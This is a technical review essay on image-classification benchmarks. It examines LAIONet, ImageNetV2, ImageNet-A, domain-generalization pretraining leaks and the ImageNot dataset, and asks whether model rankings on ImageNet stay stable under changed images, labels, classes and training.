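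Most of the texts were close in meaning to their synset. For texts with low similarity, about 200 other synsets (5% of those compared) were on average closer to the text than the right one. Shirali and Hardt conclude that text alone can't fully explain which images were selected.

This test is less convincing, because nearly all of the texts contain the class name. An ordinary search could have found those images even when the text is mostly about something else. For example, one photograph of a rocking chair has the title "SILENT ROCKER" and a joking description, with the object's name only in a tag. A low similarity score may therefore reflect how people write on Flickr.

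If ImageNet's images had been selected only by text, images with the same caption should be equally varied in ImageNet and LAION. For each text in ImageNet-Captions, Shirali and Hardt found the LAION image with the most similar caption and kept it if the similarity was above 0.7. The LAION images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the classes.

Part of this gap may come from imperfect matches. When Shirali and Hardt raised the threshold, the new images became more like ImageNet's, but a difference remained even at the highest threshold they could test. The comparison also assumes that a given caption goes with the same range of pictures on Flickr as on the rest of the web. That assumption could easily be wrong, because the same caption could go with different pictures on a product page and in a holiday album.

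The fourth test keeps LAION as the source and varies how images are chosen. Shirali and Hardt built four more datasets from LAION, requiring both the caption and the image to be similar to the class definition. From one dataset to the next, they relaxed the caption requirement and tightened the image requirement, keeping each dataset about the same size as LAIONet. The images became steadily less varied, going from more varied than ImageNet in the first dataset to less varied in the last.

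This shows directly that choosing images by their content can make a class more uniform. However, CLIP is not a human annotator, and a stricter image requirement also removes pictures with wrong captions, so some of the lost variety may have come from those errors.

### CLIP's role and the missing captions

CLIP enters the argument in three separate places, and different checks apply to each.

CLIP's text encoder chose LAIONet's captions. When MPNet, a purely textual model, replaced it, the main results held, though accuracy dropped somewhat more. A peculiarity of CLIP's text encoder therefore can't explain LAIONet's variety.

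Shirali and Hardt also used CLIP to measure how alike the images are. MPNet can't be used to check this measurement because it doesn't process images, so they repeated it with three other image encoders. A vision transformer gave nearly the same result as CLIP, and the other two showed an even larger difference between the datasets. All three were trained on the full ImageNet database, so they may have learned to represent ImageNet images of the same class as alike. The finding is more credible because CLIP, which wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels, also shows it.

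One problem remains, because LAION's makers had already filtered the collection with CLIP. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) explains that this filter compares CLIP's representations of the image and the caption and discards the pair if their similarity is below a threshold (0.3 for LAION-400M). The filter removes most of the raw data. LAIONet's causal graph is therefore not strictly correct, because each image did influence whether its pair got into LAION.

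Hong and colleagues audited the same kind of filter on DataComp's raw data. The filter was more likely to keep material related to Western countries, and it kept images from stock-photo sites at much higher rates than average. If LAION's filter behaves similarly, LAIONet is not a random sample of the web's images of pillows or hens, regardless of which text model chose the captions.

But the filter probably doesn't explain why LAIONet is more varied than ImageNet. In the fourth test, stronger selection by CLIP made images more alike, so an unfiltered LAION would probably have been even more varied.

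The MPNet version can't make up for the missing captions either. Shirali and Hardt assume that the images in ImageNet-Captions are a random subset of ImageNet, but they all come from Flickr, while the training set also drew on other search engines. The restored text may also differ from what was online when the organisers ran their searches. These problems affect the two tests that use the captions, but not the tests with ImageNetV2 or the four new LAION datasets.

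### More varied images, noisier labels

Shirali and Hardt recommend choosing candidate images by a short description instead of the full image when the goal is a varied dataset. Salaudeen and Hardt later applied this rule to classes outside ImageNet.

Choosing images by caption produces more wrong labels. Feuer and colleagues searched Flickr for 100 ImageNet classes and checked up to about 1,000 results for each by hand. The share that fitted the class ranged from 27% for "feather boa" to 99% for "chickadee". It was 41% for "hen" and 96% for "lion". For "banana" it was 80%, even though they had excluded results with dozens of other words, such as "bread" and "republic". ImageNet's annotators reached a precision of 99.7%.

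LAIONet should be cleaner than these search results, because its captions also had to match the definition and CLIP had already compared them with the images. The Flickr figures may also overstate the errors, since Feuer and colleagues judged each picture against reference photographs and may have rejected some unusual but correct ones. Shirali and Hardt looked through samples and found that most captions had the intended meaning, but they give no error rate.

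Even a modest rate of labelling errors could produce the whole drop of 5 to 12 points. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on correctly labelled images and never predicts the wrong label given to a mislabelled one. Each 1% of images with wrong labels then lowers its measured accuracy by 0.8 points, so wrong labels on 6% to 15% of the images would be enough.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain all of the drop. Strong models still lost 7 to 10 points when Shirali and Hardt kept only the 50 closest captions per class, which should have removed many wrong meanings. Most models also lost about as much on the standard ImageNetV2, whose labels people had checked. How much of the drop comes from variety alone remains uncertain.

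Caption-based selection is therefore more useful for showing that ImageNet's images are unusually uniform than for measuring exactly how much accuracy models lose on more varied ones. To measure that loss, a dataset's makers could choose images by caption and then have people remove only those that clearly don't show the object. The pictures would again influence selection, but much less than if workers picked out good examples. The ImageNetV2 results suggest that lenient annotation can keep about as much variety as LAIONet has.

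## Testing only models trained on ImageNet

Researchers usually test the same models no matter how they choose their test images. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues downloaded trained models where they could and trained the rest using commands that the models' makers had published. They therefore had one set of ImageNet-trained weights for each design and used it in every test.

Using only weights trained on ImageNet is a confound when the aim is to compare designs. Suppose design A beats design B on ImageNet only because A's makers spent longer tuning its training. A's weights will probably also recognise more bananas than B's in new Flickr photographs, in sketches and in photographs of workers' kitchens. A would lead on every test set, but B might still do better if both were trained on other images and tuned equally carefully.

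### One skill score per model

Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how classifiers can keep the same ranking when their accuracy drops sharply. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If skill and difficulty are equal, the classifier is right half the time.

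Suppose the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The model's accuracy then follows in three steps:

1. Φ(s − τ) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is below s − τ, which is the same as the probability that Z + τ is below s.
2. Z + τ is the sum of two independent normal variables, so it is also normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1.
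3. The accuracy is therefore Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Applying the inverse of Φ to an accuracy puts it on the probit scale, which is much like the logit scale. On this scale, accuracy is just (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1). With two test sets, one can solve the first equation for s and put the result into the second:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1), v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

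The skill s has dropped out, and u and v depend only on the two test sets, so every model falls on the same line. Because u is positive, the order of the models can't change.

For example, suppose both test sets have σ = 1 and the new images are half a unit harder. Then u = 1 and v = −0.354. A model with 80% accuracy falls to 68.7%, and one with 70% falls to 56.8%, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 11.9. Recht and colleagues took the slope of 1.11 on ImageNetV2 as evidence against overfitting, but in this example the slope is above 1 only because the new images are harder. Mild overfitting could lower the slope slightly and still leave it above 1.

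Real models fit the pattern closely. A probit line through only AlexNet and PNASNet predicts ImageNetV2 accuracies of 62.0% for a version of VGG-19 and 66.7% for ResNet-152. Their measured accuracies were 61.9% and 67.0%. However, Recht and colleagues stress that they offer their model of the pattern as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

The confound is that s measures the skill of one trained network, which combines the effects of its design, training images and training recipe. The same design trained on other images would have a different s, and these equations don't relate the two values. So even if the models fall on a perfect line on ImageNetV2, their designs could rank in any order after training on different data.

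### Where the line holds and where it breaks

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models for the same pattern. The table gives R², the share of variation in probit-scaled OOD accuracy that the line explains.

| Training data | OOD test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a replication | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
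| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera traps, starting from ImageNet weights | Cameras in other places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera traps, from scratch | Cameras in other places | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, even nearest-neighbour classifiers and other methods older than deep learning lie on the line. So do networks trained on as little as 1% of the images or stopped early in training. Less training moves a network down the line but not off it. A well-designed network with little training can therefore be at the same point as a poorly designed one with a lot, and their position doesn't distinguish them.

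Miller and colleagues also had networks trained on ImageNet classify CIFAR-10's images without any training on CIFAR-10. These networks followed a different line, on which accuracy fell less between the old test set and its replication. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, such networks joined the usual line. Models seem to fall on one line partly because they were trained on the same data.

The pattern fails badly on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose test images come from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so random differences between runs don't fully explain it.

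To explain both outcomes, Miller and colleagues analysed a simplified case with two classes. Each image is a point in d dimensions, and each class is a round cloud of points with spread σ. The shift multiplies the positions of the class centres by α, multiplies the spread by γ, and adds a move of size β in a random direction. For any linear classifier whose training did not depend on that direction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

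|Φ⁻¹(acc_ood) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_id)| ≤ (β / (γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

The right-hand side is the largest distance from the line, and it shrinks as d grows. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction a classifier relies on, so moving in that random direction hardly affects any classifier.

The linear trend can break if the shift depends on the models, for instance because someone chose it to lower their accuracy. It can also break if some models had extra training data that contained information about the shift, as CLIP's web data probably did, or if the shift changes the shape of the data distribution. Adding ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 changes the shape, and R² was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

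### How alike the models' mistakes are

A count of models overstates the evidence if they all behave alike. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models from Recht and colleagues' collection, which makes 2,145 pairs. They defined similarity as the share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong. If the models made their mistakes independently, a pair with error rates e₁ and e₂ would have a similarity of

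e₁e₂ + (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)

The average would then be 0.62. It was actually 0.85.

If two models each had 75.6% accuracy, the average in the collection, and their mistakes were independent, the second would be wrong on 24% of the images that the first gets wrong. At a similarity of 0.85, the second is wrong on 69% of those images.

Mania and colleagues use the similarity between models to explain why years of testing on the same images caused so little overfitting. Similar models have similar luck on a test set, so the best score among them depends less on luck. They calculate that this similarity lets researchers test about four times as many models with the same risk of error.

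Because the models share errors, 66 of them provide far fewer than 66 independent pieces of evidence for a ranking. The shared errors may come from shared training, but they could also come from blurry or mislabelled pictures, which would cause errors in any two classifiers, whatever their training data. Separating the two causes would require training the same designs on a different dataset.

### Benchmarks that cannot expose shortcuts

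When models fit the line closely, better ImageNet models are also better elsewhere, but Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the close fit may be a fault in the test. (Salaudeen also co-created ImageNot.) They are concerned with spurious correlations, or shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays, which learned to look for chest tubes because many of the patients with the condition already had one.

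Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the shifted data. For example, a model that relies on tubes to detect a disease would still do well on X-rays from a new hospital where treated patients also have tubes. Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on a shortcut, and show that the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted data disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited still had this relationship.

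ImageNet-W fits this argument, since adding a watermark changed the ranking of models with similar clean accuracy. But a benchmark isn't necessarily a good test of shortcuts just because accuracy on it has no linear relationship with clean accuracy, as plain Gaussian noise also disrupts that relationship. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can even make the correlation negative. A benchmark that can't expose shortcuts may still be a fair test of how much accuracy falls on ordinary new photographs.

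An average over an OOD test set can also hide subsets of images on which models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect to search for such subsets. They found them in widely used benchmarks, and sometimes they made up more than half of the test set. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes chest X-ray models that were better overall but worse for patients with an enlargement of the central chest cavity.

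A search for images that break a trend will find some by chance, so the existence of such subsets is weak evidence on its own. Their large size and the recognisable features their images share are stronger evidence. The overall ranking of models can evidently be stable even when the ranking is reversed on a large and meaningful part of the images.

### The same designs with and without ImageNet weights

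The most direct way to measure the confound is to compare designs with and without their ImageNet weights. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) did this in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* for 16 convolutional networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%. They trained every network on 12 other datasets, which had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each. They did so with fine-tuning, from scratch, and with fixed features (keeping the ImageNet weights and training only a simple classifier on top).

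The table gives the correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the other datasets, both on the logit scale.

| Setting | Datasets | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | All 12 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning | All 12 | 0.96 |
| From scratch | All 12 | 0.55 |
| From scratch | The 5 larger ones | 0.86 |
| From scratch | The 7 with fewer than 10,000 images | 0.29 |

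Kornblith and colleagues point out that the first two correlations could come from either the weights or the architecture. Without the weights, the correlation falls from nearly perfect to a moderate 0.55. With only 16 networks, that value is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

Much of the fall probably comes from the small datasets. A large network trained on 2,040 pictures of 102 kinds of flower has far less data than one trained on a million images, so its score may mainly reflect how well it learns from few examples. On the larger datasets the correlation is 0.86, so designs that do better on ImageNet tend to do better elsewhere too, but about a quarter of the variation is still unexplained, compared with 2% for fixed features on all 12 datasets. The two figures don't cover the same datasets, so the difference is only a rough measure of what the shared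 weights contribute.

The training recipe mattered as much as the design. Kornblith and colleagues had retrained all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same settings. When they used the publicly available weights instead, the correlation for fixed features was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four choices in the recipe for the Inception family of networks. One was label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain of its answers. The four choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but their effect on the other datasets was about as large as the difference between the best and worst networks.

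Studies that download their models inherit such differences in training recipe, so a ranking of public weights on a new dataset could easily reflect mostly the recipes. Fine-tuning reduces the problem, because the recipe had much less effect on fine-tuned networks.

### Test images chosen by a model's mistakes

ImageNet-trained models can also determine which images are in a test set. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified, so that model scores close to zero on it, whatever its general ability. Other models score lower the more of its mistakes they share.

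The size of this effect follows from the similarity Mania and colleagues measured. Suppose two models each classify 75.6% of a large pool of images correctly, and someone keeps only the images the first model gets wrong.

| Similarity to the filter | Second model's accuracy on the images kept |
|---|---|
| 0.63 (independent mistakes) | 76% |
| 0.85 (the average ImageNet pair) | 31% |
| 0.95 | 10% |
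| 1 (identical mistakes) | 0% |

All these models are equally accurate on the full pool, so the filter alone causes the 76-point spread in their accuracy on the images it keeps. The models least like the ResNet-50 score highest. A comparison on ImageNet-A between ResNets and a new kind of network will therefore favour the new kind even if it is no more robust. A filter that instead keeps the images a model gets right favours models similar to that one.

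*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve networks that are about as similar to the filter as possible without being copies of it. All are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet's training images without labels, except for a last layer trained with the labels. They scored between 1.1% and 3.3% on ImageNet-A. These scores are much lower than an average similarity to the filter would produce, so either the models' mistakes are unusually close to the filter's or the photographs are also hard in their own right, and probably both.

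OBoW scored highest of the twelve models on ImageNet-A, though it ranks only seventh on ImageNet. Its lead of 0.9 points over the next model is larger than chance would normally produce with 7,500 images. But the lead may only reflect that OBoW makes slightly different mistakes from the model used to filter the images. ImageNet-A is a useful collection of hard cases for ResNet-50 and its relatives, but a poor basis for ranking them against other designs.

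### Pretrained weights in domain generalization

Research on domain generalization has a similar problem. Researchers train a model on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, then test it on a domain that was not in the training data, such as sketches. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu et al., 2024) points out that the definition of domain generalization requires an unseen test domain but doesn't mention the weights a network starts with. Those weights normally come from training on ImageNet's labelled images.

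If the test domain is photographs, a network that starts from ImageNet weights has already been trained on more than a million photographs. Yu and colleagues found that the leak is most evident when the test domain closely resembles ImageNet and doesn't occur when the domain is very different. We would expect this pattern if the starting weights carry information about the test domain.

The leak can distort comparisons between methods as well as raise their scores. A method that changes the starting weights only a little will keep more of what the network learned from ImageNet, so it could look better at generalising to photographs than a method that learns more from the training domains.

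Training from scratch would be the safest test, but Yu and colleagues point out that almost nobody works without pretrained weights in practice, so the results would apply to few real uses. They add that most of the common datasets, such as PACS and VLCS, are too small to train a network from random weights. Kornblith and colleagues found a poor correlation on small datasets, which suggests that such a test would be noisy.

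### Which models enter the comparison

Conclusions about rankings also depend on which models the researchers picked. The twelve networks in Ozbulak and colleagues' study have the same architecture and training images, and differ mainly in their method of self-supervised learning (learning without labels). A new self-supervised method often improves ImageNet accuracy by about one percentage point over the last. The table shows accuracy for five of the twelve networks, with each one's rank in brackets.

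| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1% (1) | 61.4% (1) | 18.9% (7) | 19.2% (8) |
| SwAV | 75.0% (2) | 61.3% (2) | 18.7% (8) | 19.3% (7) |
| MoCo | 74.4% (3) | 61.1% (3) | 24.4% (1) | 26.1% (1) |
| BYOL | 73.1% (6) | 59.7% (6) | 20.6% (2) | 21.4% (3) |
| SimCLR | 67.5% (10) | 52.8% (12) | 15.1% (12) | 15.2% (12) |

Across all twelve models, the rank correlation with ImageNet is 0.92 for ImageNetV2 but only about 0.6 for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. DINO beats MoCo by 0.7 points on ImageNet but trails it by 5.5 points on ImageNet-R and 6.9 on ImageNet-Sketch. So even when models share an architecture and training images, a small gain on ImageNet may not carry over to drawings.

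The study can't establish that MoCo's learning method caused the gap. Ozbulak and colleagues used one published set of weights per method, so differences in image augmentation, training length or luck could also have caused it. The rank correlation would also have been higher in a group of models with a wider range of accuracy, since SimCLR is near the bottom on every test.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took the opposite approach and evaluated 326 public models. Several of their results contradicted earlier studies, so they repeated four of the earlier analyses with models like those used originally. Three of the four are about calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

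| Earlier finding | Models in the repeat | Did it hold in the repeat? | Result with more varied models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training improves calibration | Three pairs of convolutional networks | Yes | Calibration gets worse |
| Longer training worsens calibration | ResNets of five sizes | Yes | Calibration improves |
| More accurate models have worse calibration | Two networks | No | More accurate models have better calibration |
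| Adversarial robustness goes with robustness to corruptions and to other kinds of image | Mostly standard convolutional networks and vision transformers | Yes, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.69 | No significant correlation |

Three of the four earlier findings reappeared with a similar choice of models, which supports Hesse and colleagues' view that small pools of models caused the conflicting results. But the contrary evidence on adversarial training is weak, because it comes from 11 pairs of models and the difference isn't significant at the 5% level.

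Testing a larger pool of models doesn't remove every confound either, because the average result depends on which models the pool includes. Among convolutional networks, models that were more robust to adversarial attacks were less robust to corruptions, while among transformers they were more robust to both. Combining the two groups produces almost no correlation. The negative relationship appeared in convolutional networks trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, but not in those trained on the larger database. Adding more transformers, or more models with extra training data, could therefore change the overall result.

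### Training the designs again

Training each design from scratch, as Salaudeen and Hardt did for ImageNot, removes the influence of the ImageNet weights. It also removes any benefit from training recipes that favoured particular networks, but only if researchers tune the settings for each design equally thoroughly.

Tuning all methods equally can change a study's conclusion. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven datasets under the same conditions. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the best results of methods designed to generalise better. Some of those methods' earlier advantage may have come from better tuning.

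Reusing each design's published ImageNet settings takes less work but is less fair. Those settings come from years of work on ImageNet, and may suit the new data better for some designs than for others. A fair comparison would give every design the same number of trials over a comparable range of settings, and choose each design's settings using images that are not in the final test.

Each design also needs several runs with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the training images. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two designs with one run each has a standard deviation of 0.42 points. With five runs each, it falls to 0.19 points. Repeated runs matter most when designs have similar accuracy. They are not enough for a test like Camelyon17, on which large differences remained after ten runs.

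The extra work is mostly computing. Running ten downloaded models on a new test set requires no training, but trying 20 settings for each of ten designs and then training each design five times with its best setting takes 250 training runs. For self-supervised methods on data as large as ImageNet, Ozbulak and colleagues estimate that training several models takes weeks or months on a typical machine with eight graphics processors. Researchers could tune on a smaller sample of the images, but the best settings for that sample may not be the best for the full dataset.

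Test sets like ImageNet-A need a different remedy. Makers who want to keep only hard images can filter with models from several families, so that the set doesn't reflect the mistakes of just one. Fewer images remain if every filter model has to misclassify them. Two typical ImageNet models with 75.6% accuracy both miss about 17% of a pool, and two with independent mistakes both miss only 6%. A larger share of the remaining images will also be mislabeled, since every good model appears to fail on an image with a wrong label, so people will have to check the labels. Makers can avoid the filter by choosing hard conditions in advance, as Barbu and colleagues did for ObjectNet.

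## ImageNot: changing images, source, classes, labels and training at once

Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset on the scale of ImageNet, to differ from ImageNet in images, source, classes and labelling. It has its own training images, so models don't have to start from ImageNet weights. In April 2024 they reported that six well-known architectures, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A December 2025 revision extended the result to nine architectures.

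### From captions to 1,000 classes

The images come from LAION-5B, the larger of the two LAION collections. Like the makers of LAIONet, Salaudeen and Hardt chose them by caption. They compared the captions with WordNet's definitions using RoBERTa, a language model that handles only text and so cannot have learned from ImageNet's pictures. Salaudeen and Hardt took eight steps:

1. They listed every noun synset that occurs in LAION-5B's captions.
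2. They removed the synsets that belong to ImageNet's classes or their synonyms.
3. They dropped synsets with too few image-caption pairs.
4. They placed the rest in WordNet's tree and kept only the ends of its branches. If "soup" and "borscht" had both got this far, only "borscht" would have stayed.
5. They removed synsets that a text classifier flagged as unsafe.
6. They set aside captions that mention more than one of the remaining classes.
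7. They measured how similar each class's definition is to its best-matching captions, and dropped the class if the average was below 0.82.
8. They kept the 1,000 classes with the highest average similarity.

Each class then received 1,000 images. No human annotators took part, although people did write the captions on which the labels depend.

The last step in choosing the classes favours things that people caption in words close to a dictionary definition, and probably leaves out many ambiguous words. Salaudeen and Hardt's description of the classes as "deliberately arbitrary" is therefore not quite right, and the labels are likely to be cleaner than those of 1,000 classes picked at random from LAION.

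CLIP also somewhat influenced the choice of classes, because LAION's makers had used it to filter the collection. A class whose pictures CLIP matches poorly to their captions would lose many of its pairs and could then fail the size requirement in step 3. The filter also removed individual pictures, so all nine designs were trained and tested on images that CLIP, itself a neural network, had already matched to their captions.

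### How different the two datasets are

Salaudeen and Hardt trained a ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, to tell which of the two datasets an image came from. It was right 97.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even with 1,000 training images, it did clearly better than chance.

This confirms that the datasets differ, but it's a weak measure of how much. ImageNet and ImageNot have no classes in common, so the network could have done well just by recognising dogs. It could also have used traces of resizing, as the networks in "Name That Dataset" apparently did. A stricter test would compare only images from closely related classes.

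ImageNot and ImageNet have enough related classes to try this. Their class lists don't overlap, but 23% of the classes' parent categories in WordNet do, so some ImageNot classes are siblings of ImageNet classes. The two sets of classes also form WordNet trees of nearly the same size, with 1,877 and 1,860 nodes. But ImageNot has no dense cluster like ImageNet's dog breeds, and its classes are more general, with a median WordNet depth of eight levels instead of ten.

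More general classes should contain more varied pictures, and Salaudeen and Hardt report that images of the same class are less alike in ImageNot. They reverse this in one sentence of their paper, but the rest of the passage is clear. ImageNot's labels are also much noisier. The best design reaches about 60% accuracy on ImageNot and about 85% on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt attribute the gap to both wrong labels and more varied images, but don't separate the two effects.

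### Training nine designs again

For each family of designs, Salaudeen and Hardt picked the version with the best reported accuracy on ImageNet, such as ResNet-152 instead of ResNet-18. They ranked the designs on ImageNet using published weights, then trained each one on ImageNot from random weights.

The ImageNot researchers knew which ranking of models to expect and were aware that this could mislead them, since someone who keeps adjusting the settings until every model ranks as expected will confirm any ranking. They therefore set two limits in advance. Each design got a fixed number of training runs, and they could widen the range of settings only if some model failed to train, and then had to widen it for all models. They started with the settings used to train the published ImageNet weights.

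The order was the same on both datasets. The table also lists the main settings for ImageNot. An epoch is one pass through the training images, and "mixing" means training on blends or collages of two pictures. Runs could end early if accuracy stopped improving.

| Rank on both | Design | Epochs in the recipe | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EfficientNet V2 Large | 600 | Yes |
| 2 | ConvNeXt Large | 600 | Yes |
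| 3 | Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 300 | Yes |
| 4 | ResNet-152 | 90 | No |
| 5 | Inception V3 | 90 | No |
| 6 | DenseNet-161 | 90 | No |
| 7 | MobileNet V3 Large | 600 | No |
| 8 | VGG-19 | 90 | No |
| 9 | AlexNet | 90 | No |

The top three designs are the only three whose recipes include mixing, so design and recipe vary together, and the recipes come from ImageNet. A ResNet-152 with a modern recipe might well have ranked higher on both datasets. Recipes can make that much difference. In the tests with generated images, two vision transformers of the same size but with different recipes were further apart than ViT and ResNet-152.

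The April 2024 version partly answers this objection. Salaudeen and Hardt trained all six designs on ImageNot with the same optimiser and schedule and a choice of four learning rates, and the designs still ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. However, the shared settings were not neutral, because the schedule and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) were those of EfficientNet V2, which ranked first. The best accuracy was only about 50%, ten points lower than in the revision, which suggests that the training recipe contributes a good deal. The six designs also did not include the vision transformer.

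Testing each new model's architecture together with its training recipe makes sense for judging whether researchers would have recognised the model as progress, because its inventors presented the two together. But the experiment gives less reason to credit the architectures alone.

The limits on tuning also make the comparison unequal, because the ImageNet scores reflect more than a decade of tuning and the ImageNot scores only a handful of runs. That should make agreement less likely, so the matching order is somewhat more impressive. The researchers still have some discretion in deciding when a model has "failed to train". To remove it, someone who does not know which design is which could make that decision.

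### What the equal ratios mean

Salaudeen and Hardt also compared the size of the improvements, by dividing each design's accuracy by AlexNet's. Accuracy ranges from 0.57 (AlexNet) to 0.85 (EfficientNet V2) on ImageNet, and from about 0.40 to 0.60 on ImageNot:

ImageNet: 0.85 / 0.57 ≈ 1.49

ImageNot: 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.50

The best design is about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. Across all nine designs, the ratios of each design's accuracy to AlexNet's on the two datasets fit a line with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

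The claim of "the same improvements" is true only when improvement is measured as a ratio of accuracies. EfficientNet V2 leads AlexNet by 28 percentage points on ImageNet but by 20 on ImageNot, and it makes 65% fewer errors than AlexNet on ImageNet but only 33% fewer on ImageNot. Neither comparison contradicts the ranking of the models.

Wrong labels could produce equal ratios by themselves. With 1,000 classes, a model will hardly ever guess the particular wrong label that an image happens to have, so

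measured accuracy ≈ share of correct labels × accuracy on correctly labelled images

Replacing 30% of the labels in ImageNet's test set with random ones would lower EfficientNet V2's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 and AlexNet's from 0.57 to 0.7 × 0.57 = 0.399. These are almost exactly their scores on ImageNot. All designs would lose the same proportion of their accuracy, so the ratios between their accuracies would stay the same.

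This explains why a slope near 1 is less of a coincidence than it seems, but it doesn't show that 30% of ImageNot's labels are wrong, since varied images and noisy training labels also lower accuracy. The correlation of 0.99 is also partly due to AlexNet, which is far less accurate than the other eight designs. One distant point like that raises a correlation even if the rest are scattered. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against interpreting their slope like the one for ImageNetV2, because the two sets of models learned different tasks.

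### CIFAR-10 and altered test images

ImageNet has also been a useful source of starting weights for other tasks, so Salaudeen and Hardt checked whether ImageNot would have worked equally well. They tested this on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 24 runs per model and three random restarts.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Starting from ImageNet weights | Starting from ImageNot weights |
|---|---|---|
| All layers (fine-tuning) | Slope 0.29, correlation 0.95 | Slope 0.26, correlation 0.83 |
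| Last layer only | Slope 0.32 | Slope 0.30 |

The slopes give the gain in CIFAR-10 accuracy for each extra point of accuracy on the pretraining dataset. They are similar, so a better ImageNot model also tends to be a better starting point for training on CIFAR-10. The correlation is lower for ImageNot, but with nine models a value of 0.83 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.4 to 0.96, so the difference may be due to chance.

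ImageNet's weights gave higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 than ImageNot's, especially when only the last layer was trained. Salaudeen and Hardt attribute this to ImageNot's noisy labels. Subject matter may also contribute, because six of CIFAR-10's ten classes are animals, including dogs and birds, which ImageNet covers in great detail and ImageNot deliberately avoids. A fairer comparison would use a task that is equally different from both datasets.

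Salaudeen and Hardt also trained the designs from scratch on CIFAR-10 alone. Accuracy ranged from 89% to 95%, and designs changed rank only where their error bars overlapped. The error bars overlapped for most of the best models, so the CIFAR-10 results can confirm the broad ranking but not the order of the top models.

Salaudeen and Hardt also tested the trained networks on 17 versions of the test images, made up of the original and 16 altered copies, with changes such as blurring, cropping, rotation, inverted colours and removal of colour. On average over these versions, the order of the networks remained close to the original order. ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNet V2 on both datasets, and among the networks trained on ImageNot, MobileNet V3 did slightly better than expected. In the 2024 version of the paper, which also reported each alteration separately, the order was less stable on ImageNot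 than on ImageNet. They suspect that the limited tuning was responsible.

These alterations again pair clean images with changed ones, so the new order again tends to follow the old one. They add little to the main result, which is based on the unaltered images.

### What follows from removing all five confounds

The nine designs kept their order on ImageNot without Flickr images, reused images, ImageNet's class list, human annotation or ImageNet-trained weights. If model rankings on earlier test sets had been stable only because of one of these five factors, the order should have broken down. The agreement between rankings therefore did not depend on any of them. For designs this far apart, this result is better evidence about the cause of stable rankings than any single test set with ImageNet's classes could give.

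The confounds may still have helped preserve the ranking of models with similar accuracy. Two networks half a percentage point apart could keep their order on ImageNetV2 because it has the same dog breeds as ImageNet, and a comparison of nine landmark designs can't rule this out.

ImageNot also cannot explain why accuracy falls on other datasets. AlexNet scores about 17 points lower on ImageNot than on ImageNet, and EfficientNet V2 about 25 points lower, but the images, source, classes, labels and training all changed at once, so no one can tell how much of the gap comes from the classes or the labels. The gaps also don't measure how much accuracy a trained ImageNet model loses on other data, because each network was tested on the same kind of images it was trained on.

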